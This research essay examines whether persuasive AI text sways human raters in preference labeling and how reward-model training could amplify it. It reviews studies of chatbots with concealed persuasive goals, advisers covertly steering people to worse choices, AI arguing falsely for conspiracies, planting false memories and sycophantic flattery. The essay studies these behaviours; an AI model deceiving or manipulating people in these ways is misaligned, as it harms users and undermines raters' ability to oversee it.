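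The mechanisms with the best support in AI experiments need only text, so they can work in a single message. Conversations persuaded people more than static messages in the British experiments, probably largely because the conversations contained more arguments and people spent longer on them. Taking turns may help indirectly by holding people's attention. Many people who would read 1,900 words spread over six or seven replies to their own messages might skim the same words in a single block.

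An AI needs more than one turn to answer objections it couldn't have foreseen. Turns may matter most for people with unusual reasons for their views, such as those who believe a new conspiracy theory, and conversation outperformed static text by the most in experiments with such people. To measure what the turns themselves add, researchers could have other people read the AI's side of a conversation as one continuous text. These readers would get the same claims in the same number of words, but the answers would address someone else's objections.

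## How closely does rating one response resemble reading a persuasive message?

Reading a static message is the task in the persuasion experiments that most resembles rating a response. But most responses that raters judge are about uncontroversial subjects, and few are meant to change anyone's view. Some raters also talk with the model while they judge it, so a static message is the wrong comparison for them.

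### Raters who rank and raters who chat

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, they ranked between four and nine replies. Ranking four replies gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

Nine 300-word replies to one prompt would give a contractor 2,700 words to read, more than the roughly 1,900 words the AI wrote in an average conversation in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the replies would largely repeat each other, and in that study the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

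For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, also collected in 2022, workers instead held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker chose one, and the conversation continued from it. In the helpfulness part, workers picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to draw out harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. A worker who asked this model about congestion charges would be much like a participant in the conversation group of a persuasion experiment, since each reply responds to what they typed. But the worker also chooses which reply the conversation builds on, which participants in the British experiments couldn't do.

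PRISM, the feedback dataset with the question about the South African president, combines the two designs. Participants scored opening replies from up to four models, kept talking to the model they had scored highest, and scored two replies at each later turn. The researchers asked participants to have some of these conversations about values or controversial subjects.

More recent training also draws on both kinds of judgment. The "preference selection" that Anthropic listed in September 2026 could describe either design. In its 2025 account of ChatGPT's sycophancy, OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its reward signals. Someone who clicks thumbs-up may be ten turns into a conversation about a decision they face. These users, and workers who chat, are exposed to the full persuasive effect of a conversation. The question of whether a static message's effect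 carries over applies only to raters who read finished replies.

### When the replies are already finished

The table compares the static group of a typical persuasion experiment with a task in which the rater reads finished replies.

| Feature | Static message in an experiment | Finished replies in a labeling task | Expected influence on the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | about 200 to 640 words | from a single name to several hundred words per reply | lower for short replies, similar for long ones |
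| Number of texts | one | two to nine, on the same prompt | lower if the replies disagree, the same or higher if they agree |
| Attention | participants agree to read, often for a minimum time | raters earn money by reading, and may hurry | similar or somewhat lower |
| Subject | a contested issue, often one on which views move easily | mostly writing tasks and factual questions | much lower on average |
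| Purpose of the text | to change a view | to answer a request | lower |
| Reader's task | to state their own view again | to decide which reply is better | unclear |

The 200-word messages in the British experiments moved attitudes by 6 to 7 percentage points. A 300-word reply about congestion charges has room for as many claims, but a one-line answer doesn't.

Competing replies could cancel each other out, as an experiment on conspiracy theories suggests. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a theory they were unsure of. The researchers randomly instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and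 arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The researchers then told the people whose belief had risen that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

An opposing text can therefore undo a persuasive one, though in this case the opposing text came with a warning. The replies that a rater compares often don't oppose each other. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between replies from models that OpenAI had trained on its contractors' example answers. Models with similar training are likely to lean the same way on a policy question. The rater would then see the same slant in every reply, which could shift their opinion without showing up in their choices.

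Raters are more attentive than most people who meet persuasive AI text outside a laboratory. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion studies exaggerate AI's power because participants, by definition, engage with the text. When one American campaign in 2026 sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Raters resemble the study participants rather than the voters in this respect, because reading is their job. But raters paid per task have a reason to skim, while readers of the cancer screening pamphlet had to spend at least three minutes on it.

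The largest difference is in the subject, because few of the responses people rate are probably about contested issues. In a sample of InstructGPT's prompts, 45.6% asked for new text, such as a story, and 16% asked the model to rewrite, summarize, classify or extract something. Open questions made up 12.4% and chat 8.4%. Even if one in ten of those open questions and chats touched on a contested issue, that would be only about 2% of all prompts. The sample comes from early users of OpenAI's developer tools, and people now ask chatbots about many more things, so the share could be higher today.

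Persuasion researchers, by contrast, tend to choose issues and participants that leave room for opinions to change. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used 60 issues because those issues had shown relatively strong effects in the British experiments. Costello's team kept only people whose confidence in their theory was between 25 and 75 out of 100. The effects in both studies are probably larger than those the same texts would have on a randomly chosen issue.

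### Overt and incidental persuasion

Most persuasion experiments test overt persuasion, in which a whole text or chat argues for a view. Ordinary chatbot replies are more likely to persuade incidentally, by favoring a view while answering something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared the two in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single chat that openly tried to persuade them.

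Over the eight weeks, the covert arguments moved people's attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers varied as much as they did before the conversation in the transparency study (a standard deviation of 25.7 points), the standardized effects would equal about 0.9 and 9 points on a 0-100 scale. The overt conversation would then have shifted attitudes roughly as much as the conversations in the British experiments did.

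Low exposure probably explains part of the gap. The stealth chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may not mention it for two months. How much of the gap low exposure explains depends on how many people raised the topic.

Suppose an overt static message has two thirds of the effect of the overt conversation, or 0.24 standard deviations. If a reply that argues in passing persuades as well as that message, the topic would have needed to come up for only 14% of participants to produce the average stealth effect of 0.034 (0.034 / 0.24), and low exposure would explain the whole difference between stealth and an overt message. If the topic came up for half of the participants, the effect on them would be 0.068, or 28% of the effect of an overt message. If it came up for everyone, the stealth effect would be only 14% as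 large as that of an overt message, and exposure would explain none of the difference.

Fading could also have reduced the stealth effect, because some of the stealth arguments were weeks old by the end of the eight weeks, when the overt conversation took place. If half of the influence had faded, the topic would have needed to come up for 28% of participants instead of 14%. But influence doesn't always fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgments more lenient or more strict, and the shifts were larger two weeks later.

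The true effect of stealth could also be larger than the estimate because of chance. If Kalla's three groups were of equal size, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's earlier attitudes. The true effect could then be as large as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the overt conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This argument only partly applies to raters. As in Kalla's experiment, any one policy will rarely come up in their work, so eight weeks of labeling would probably do little to change a rater's view of it. But when a prompt does concern the policy, the rater reads the replies closely and chooses between them immediately. The relevant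 figure for that case is the effect on people who encountered the argument, rather than an average that includes many who never did. On the assumptions above, that effect is between 0.034 and about 0.24 standard deviations, or roughly 1 to 6 points on a 0-100 scale.

Slanted text can influence people substantially even when they meet it incidentally, provided everyone sees it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote essays on issues such as the death penalty and fracking. An AI suggested next words that favored one side, and the writers' opinions moved toward that side without their noticing. Warning them about the bias beforehand didn't stop the shift. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the research appeared in *Science Advances*.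 But these people wrote under the AI's influence, and putting a view into one's own words may change opinions more than reading it in someone else's, as a rater does.

An experiment on historical facts more closely resembles rating a response. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, chatbots' answers to neutral questions about history influenced people's opinions even when the facts were accurate. Many prompts in preference labeling are also neutral requests for information. An answer can be slanted by which facts it includes, and a rater who checks each fact would find nothing wrong.

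Advocacy is also hard to separate from ordinary help. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five language models and artificial users, starting from questions people had asked on Reddit. Another model, used to label persuasive techniques, found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models that had not been told to persuade, and in 63.4% of 372 popular human answers to the same questions. Appeals to logic were the most common technique in the models' replies, at 68.9%, followed by framing at 34.3%.

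These figures don't mean that every reply is an attempt at persuasion, because the 40 techniques include giving a logical reason and offering encouragement, which any decent advice does. Longer replies also have more chances to include one. Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so their audit shows that ordinary replies contain persuasive techniques but not that those replies change anyone's mind.

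### Knowing what a text is for

A rater usually doesn't know whether a reply has a purpose beyond answering the prompt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* shows that people who do know resist persuasion more. In that experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The survey told everyone that the chatbot was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group learned nothing further, and another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

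Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that learned nothing further, by 13.1 points in the group with the label, and by 6.3 points in the group that saw the instructions. Every group had the persuasive chat, so these are before-to-after changes. The label made no difference, probably because 98% to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI even without it. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their minds, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

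Raters also know that an AI wrote the text, and this result suggests that knowing this doesn't protect them. They aren't given instructions to read or told about a campaign, so if anything they have less reason to be on guard than the people whose views moved by 13 points.

Warnings work less well in some settings. In the book-shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them. With a "Sponsored" label and advance notice that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% still did, and the difference could be due to chance. Telling people that some products are sponsored gives them less information about what to resist than showing them the chatbot's instructions word for word, which may be why the effect was smaller.

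Salvi and colleagues also told one chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, and 40.7% of its customers picked a sponsored book. That is about 14 percentage points more than with the chatbot that described the books neutrally, while the chatbot that was free to persuade as it liked gained 34 points. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, since a chatbot can't push hard without showing its intent. The same restraint probably weakened Kalla's stealth chatbot, and it would limit how far a reply could influence a rater while still looking like a plain answer.

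Grading might put people on their guard, as a disclosure does, because looking for mistakes in a text is a way of arguing with it. But that depends on what the rater is looking for. OpenAI's contractors had to work out what the user wanted, and when its criteria conflicted during training, the company put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness. A rater with that priority may pay more attention to whether a reply helps the user than to whether its conclusion is right. To find out whether grading makes people more guarded, researchers could give everyone the same persuasive text, ask half to read it and half to grade it against a competing text, and then measure both groups' attitudes.

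### How people rated an AI that was persuading them

Several persuasion experiments asked participants what they thought of the AI. Their answers are the closest available evidence on whether persuasive text gets better ratings, although each participant saw only one AI and answered after a whole conversation. The table shows the ratings from the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues.

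| Measure | AI arguing for the conspiracy theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief toward the AI's side (0-100 scale) | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased rather than unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Share of its supporting claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |

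The two AIs were about equally persuasive (the 1.5-point gap could be chance), but people rated the one arguing for the conspiracy higher on everything except bias, where the two hardly differed. The share of its claims that were false was also more than twice as large. The researchers found the same pattern of ratings when they repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o. In that experiment, 22.8% of the claims for the conspiracy were false, compared with 4.5% of the claims against it.

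The difference in argument strength was 0.33 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who heard the case for the conspiracy would give a higher score than a random person who heard the case against it about 59% of the time. This percentage illustrates the size of the difference, but it doesn't predict how raters would choose between two replies side by side.

One sentence in the paper says that, with the four experiments pooled, ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for the AI arguing against the conspiracy, and trust in AI was 0.09 higher. The abstract and the discussion both say the opposite. The sentence is probably a mistake, since 0.09 is also how much higher trust was for the AI arguing *for* the conspiracy in each of the first two experiments.

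Costello and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher ratings of the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so this AI affirmed their judgment while the other challenged it. Its arguments may also have contained more surprises. Both explanations could apply to preference labeling, where a rater may favor a reply because it leans toward what they already half believe or tells them something new, whether or not it changes their mind.

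People can also be satisfied with advice that works against them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to rate four options in everyday dilemmas, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, then to discuss them with an AI adviser and rate them again. Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and some of these were also given manipulation tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, an adviser with a hidden goal earned 100 points for steering the person to the option it was promoting and none if the person chose the best one.

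In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden goal, 41.5% with the goal and the tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral adviser. In the purchases, the two manipulative advisers both reached about 60%. (For the neutral adviser, the 2025 paper gives 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results.)

| Adviser | Called it helpful (purchases) | Called it helpful (emotional dilemmas) | Mentioned ulterior motives (purchases) |
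|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Hidden goal | 86.8% | 86.4% | 13.2% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% |

The ratings did reflect some of the manipulation. In the purchases, approval was 11 to 19 points lower for advisers with a hidden goal, and some people mentioned ulterior motives without being asked. But each group had only about 39 people, so 19 points is about seven of them. Adding tactics made advisers look more suspicious without making them more effective, so people marked down clumsy manipulation more than successful manipulation. In the emotional dilemmas, the plain hidden goal barely lowered approval but more than tripled the share of harmful choices.

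However, these people judged an adviser on its own. A rater who saw a neutral reply next to a manipulative one might notice that only one mentioned a subscription fee. Side-by-side comparison could protect raters from visibly bad advice, but it would do little if both replies came from a model with the same hidden goal.

In other experiments, too, people's satisfaction didn't show how much they had been persuaded. Salvi and colleagues found that people whom the chatbot had steered toward sponsored books valued their choice at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion. Walter's participants enjoyed chatting with the AI more than reading a list of arguments, but the chat was no more persuasive. Ratings worsened more clearly when people learned the AI's purpose. In the transparency experiment, everyone used the same chatbot, but those who saw its instructions rated it 5 points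 colder out of 100 than those who saw only the AI label, and rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale.

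## Do people judge AI answers better when they can ask questions than when they only read?

Researchers can mark answers to factual questions right or wrong, unlike opinions, so they have used such questions to test whether people catch an AI's errors more often when they can question it. Questioning the AI could help people or mislead them. Suppose an AI falsely claims that a character in a story betrayed his crew, and the person judging the claim hasn't read the story. If she can ask for the passage that proves it, she may notice that the AI has none. But the AI may instead answer with more details that hint at betrayal, and make her surer of the false claim.

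Both could happen at once and cancel out. Suppose an AI argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. Let *a* be the share of judges who accept its answer when it is right, and *b* the share who accept its answer when it is wrong. Then:

accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

Consider a test in which half of the AI's answers are right. If asking questions makes people 10 points more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, their accuracy stays the same. If it only makes them 10 points less likely to accept wrong answers, their accuracy rises by 5 points. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that a conversation has no influence.

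In the experiments so far, asking questions has made little difference to how accurately people judge AI answers. Hearing a second AI argue for the opposite answer has made a bigger difference.

### One AI adviser or two rivals

Researchers studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than the people do often use two procedures. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. The researchers choose the answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge knows it may be wrong. In debate, two AIs argue for rival answers and attack each other's case, and the judge picks an answer.

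*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, because the judge has to evaluate a single AI that may be arguing well for a false claim. In ordinary RLHF, nobody tells the model to mislead the rater.

Comparing two responses is somewhere between debate and consultancy. The rater chooses between two texts, as in a debate, but neither was written to expose the other's mistakes, and both may contain the same one. Unlike a judge in a consultancy, a rater who reads finished responses can't ask questions.

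### Reading a transcript or taking part in it

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct comparison of reading and asking. In the main experiment, 21 people answered two-choice questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. GPT-4-Turbo had the full story and argued for an answer over three rounds, and software marked which of its quotations came from the text. Transcripts were limited to 900 words in both procedures so that debate judges didn't simply get more information.

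Each procedure had two versions. In the interactive version, the judge could ask questions or comment between rounds. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript and chose an answer. For static consultancy, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in the transcript. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy, but the same design would show what taking part in the conversation adds to persuasion.

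Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Khan and colleagues found that judges were as accurate when they only read a debate (static) as when they could also ask questions (interactive). This surprised them, because questions let judges steer a debate toward whatever they are unsure about. The four versions shared 953 judgments, or about 240 each, so the study could have missed a true difference of up to about 6 points in either direction.

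Questions may have helped slightly more in consultancy than in debate. Debate was more accurate than consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). With about 240 judgments per version, an ordinary comparison of two percentages would give those p-values for leads of roughly 11 and 7 points. Since debate was equally accurate in both versions, consultancy was probably about 4 points more accurate when judges could ask their own questions. That gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

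Khan and colleagues also ran the procedures with AI models as judges. Judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds of questions, because AIs that argued for the wrong answer became less convincing. But they became less accurate when the researchers made the AI more persuasive by having it write up to 32 versions of each argument and use the one most likely to win approval. The same method made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the AI arguing for the right answer more than its opponent.

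The researchers read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistakes in consultancies, static and interactive together, the questions had failed to bring out the key evidence. The AI quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. A judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether none exists or the AI is withholding it. Questions expose a weak answer only if the judge knows what to ask for and the AI provides it.

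### How often judges accepted a wrong answer

The earlier study by Michael and colleagues shows that the persuader's skill matters a lot. Its judges also answered questions about stories they couldn't read, and they could ask questions in every condition. The debaters and consultants were either people, many from New York University's debate team, or GPT-4.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judges who accepted a wrong answer in consultancy |
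|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 84% | 74% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 13% |

By the formula above, human consultants convinced about 88% of judges when the consultants were right and 40% when they were wrong, or 64% on average. GPT-4 convinced 74% when it was right and 13% when it was wrong, or about 44% on average. The human consultants were more persuasive, and their judges were less accurate.

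Judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87% correct) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to give it away. This result is now mostly of historical interest, since AI was more persuasive than elite human debaters in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Questioning a single skilled consultant also took time and left judges overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the correct answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. Judges averaged 4.0 rounds with a human consultant and 2.7 in a human debate. On average, they scored lower with a consultant than they would have by giving each answer a 50% chance and stopping immediately.

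*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) later used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in both roles. The model argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements before and after the procedure.

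People who read a finished debate, with three arguments of up to 100 words from each side, went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who questioned a single AI (the consultancy condition) went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that is probably chance. Reading two opposing cases therefore improved judgments, and questioning one AI didn't. The final gap of 9 points is less certain than the improvement, because the debate group started out less accurate and both groups were small, with about 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, estimated from the percentages.

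Another group in the study by Carro and colleagues read a debate and then discussed it with two more AIs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each arguing for one of the statements. Accuracy was 54.3% after reading and 57.1% after the discussion, a net gain of about three correct answers among roughly 105 people. The discussion therefore improved accuracy only slightly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% to 60.0%). Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right, so a rater's confidence may not be a good sign that a label is reliable.

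Debate doesn't always help this much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over consultancy. In the experiments on stories, AI judges became less accurate with both debate and consultancy when Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations and left only the arguments. Raters who compare two responses usually see neither verified quotations nor a rebuttal of the other response, so they probably get less protection than these debate judges did.

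### Questioning an AI that isn't trying to mislead

Consultants in these experiments are told to defend an answer even if it is false. An ordinary chatbot makes mistakes without being told to defend them, so asking it questions may be more helpful for judging its answers.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One set of questions came from exams in specialized subjects, and the other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

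| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People who had simply copied the model's best answers would have scored about 66%, so those who chatted with it must have rejected some of its errors or added knowledge of their own. They developed ways of questioning it that a reader can't use:

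- They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them.
- They asked whether each option was true or false, and restarted the chat each time to see whether the model contradicted itself.
- They asked for quotations from the story and looked them up.

These results come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer in each group of five for doing better alone than the model did. The study also had no group that read a fixed answer and explanation, which might have helped almost as much as conversation did. Participants sometimes believed false claims that the model made confidently. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the chatbot, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

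*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat with a fixed text. (XAI stands for explainable AI, tools that show how a model reached its prediction.) In a pilot study, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how the weather, the time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. One group could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other could look up written answers to common questions. Everyone then made new predictions without either kind of help.

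Both groups did better than the faulty model, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with the model's 121. The chatbot group was no better than the other group at predicting rentals, understanding the model or identifying where it went wrong. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and a study with about 21 people per group can reliably detect only a very large difference.

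*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a larger study of 306 people deciding on loan applications, compared a chat interface with a fixed dashboard and found clear over-reliance, meaning people followed the AI's advice when they shouldn't have. Rahman, Cowan and Desai review such research in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) and conclude that dialogue can help people follow an AI when it is right, but can also make them rely on it too much when it is wrong. Both *a* and *b* in the formula would then rise, and average accuracy would depend on how often the AI is right.

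### When the AI leads the conversation

The clearest evidence that conversation gives an AI more chances to mislead comes from an experiment on memory. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes interviews with witnesses to a robbery, in which some questions contained false details. These questions produced false memories in 21.6% of responses when asked in a written survey, 26.8% when asked by a chatbot with a fixed script, and 36.4% when asked by a chatbot that could respond freely to what people said. A week later, the last figure was 36.8%.

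That chatbot could confirm a false answer as correct, and it kept suggesting the false detail when people said they were unsure, neither of which a survey can do. But the chatbot asked the questions, whereas in consultancy the judge does. People might be less easily misled when they control the conversation.

An AI can use what it knows about a person to persuade them. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 240 people ranked three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, and ranked them again. With the same recommendation and evidence, 59.2% of participants reconsidered their ranking when the AI fitted its arguments to their background and values, compared with 35.0% when it didn't.

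Participants whose AI tailored its arguments felt more influenced, but they didn't rate it detectably higher for correctness, trustworthiness or quality. People who started further from its recommendation moved more toward it, yet judged its advice less correct. An AI's influence in a conversation can therefore grow without its ratings rising. The experiment can't show whether asking questions improves judgment, because it had no correct ranking to compare answers with and no group that only read the advice.

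The evidence doesn't support a strong version of either prediction. In direct comparisons, judges who could ask their own questions were between zero and about 4 points more accurate than judges who only read, and these gains were all small enough to be chance. The only clear difference supports the prediction that conversation misleads people, and it comes from an AI that led the conversation and had false details to plant. A rater who can only read probably misses few errors that questions would have caught, at least when the AI is good at hiding its weak points.

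### Flattery in one reply and in a live chat

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much, can distort people's judgment of their own behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied its effects in both formats in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, running three experiments on conflicts between people, such as family disputes.

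In two of the experiments, with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined being the person in a conflict and read a single AI-written reply. The conflicts came from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. Some participants read a reply that approved of the person's behavior, and others read one that agreed with the community. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

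The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were on a 1-to-7 scale after an approving AI than after a disapproving one.

| Outcome | One reply, first experiment | One reply, second experiment | Eight-turn chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality rating of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
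| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The single reply had a larger effect than the chat on every measure, but that doesn't show that reading influences people more than chatting does. The readers had just learned of an imaginary conflict and had little reason to hold a firm view of it. The people who chatted had lived through theirs and probably already had opinions that were harder to change. Cheng and colleagues would have needed another group, who read a single reply about their own conflict, to separate the effect of the format from that of the kind of conflict.

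The figures also overstate the effect of flattery alone. None of the experiments had a neutral reply for comparison, so each figure combines the effect of an AI that told people they were right with the effect of one that told them they were wrong. If the two effects were equal in size, flattery accounts for half of each figure.

An earlier version of the report, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes how the researchers controlled the single replies. They chose dilemmas in which GPT-4o had sided with the poster against the community, and used those replies as the approving ones. GPT-4o then rewrote them to disapprove, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping its own style. Participants had to read the reply paragraph by paragraph, then write down their impressions and draft a message to the other person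 in the conflict. They therefore engaged with the reply more than someone skimming an answer would.

In the second reading experiment, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told an AI wrote it rated it lower in quality and trusted it less, but it changed their judgment of the conflict about as much as it changed the others'.

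The reading experiments resemble preference labeling more closely than the live chat does. A rater often reads a stranger's prompt, imagines what that person wants and judges a finished reply, much as these participants did. Reading one approving reply changed their view of who was in the wrong, and they also rated that reply higher. But each participant saw only one reply, and a rater who compared both kinds might not prefer the approving one by the same margin.

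## What could training on ratings do with a small effect of a single message?

If persuasive text won a rater over only a few extra times in a hundred, the effect would hardly matter for any single rating. But developers fit a reward model to many ratings and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This training can amplify a small effect, keep it small or remove it, depending largely on how else the candidate responses differ.

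### One choice, worked by hand

Suppose a rater compares response A with response B. Each response has a quality q, meaning how well it meets the criteria the rater is supposed to apply, and a persuasiveness p, meaning how far it would move a reader's opinion. A simple model gives the chance that the rater picks A:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((Δq + βΔp) / σ)

Δq is A's quality minus B's, and Δp is A's persuasiveness minus B's. The rater's susceptibility, β, is how much a unit of persuasiveness counts toward the choice compared with a unit of quality. The noise, σ, covers haste, mood and personal taste. Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%. The model closely resembles Bradley-Terry, with the reward split into quality and persuasiveness.

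We can measure q and p in standard deviations across the responses a chatbot might write to the same prompt. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, raters agree that often when σ is about 1, so the example uses σ = 1.

No study has measured β. In the invented example of the trip downtown, a paragraph in favor of the congestion charge raised a response's share of choices from 50% to 54%. If the paragraph made the response one unit more persuasive and left its quality alone, β would be 0.1, because Φ(0.1) is 54%. Now let the response with the paragraph also be half a unit worse than its rival:

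- Without any influence on the rater: Φ(−0.5) = 30.9%
- With the influence: Φ(−0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = Φ(−0.4) = 34.5%

Raters still choose the better response about two times in three. A rater with this β would give up only a tenth of a unit of quality for one unit of persuasiveness.

### Picking the best of twelve

A reward model trained on many such choices learns roughly r = q + βp, because the noise of individual raters averages out. The developer can then have the chatbot write several candidates and keep the one with the highest reward. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 2 candidates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 12 is 1.63 above, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above, so going from 12 to 20 adds little.

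Each of those figures is a gain in reward. The gain in persuasiveness is that figure multiplied by the correlation between reward and persuasiveness, which depends on how the candidates vary. The table uses β = 0.1 except in the fourth row, where the rater is immune to persuasion.

| Situation | Correlation of reward with persuasiveness | Gain in persuasiveness, best of 12 | Gain, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
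| Quality and persuasiveness vary equally and are unrelated | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Quality varies only a fifth as much as persuasiveness | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Better responses tend to be less persuasive (correlation −0.2) | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Better responses tend to be more persuasive (correlation 0.2), β = 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| The reward model can't detect quality at all | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.87 |

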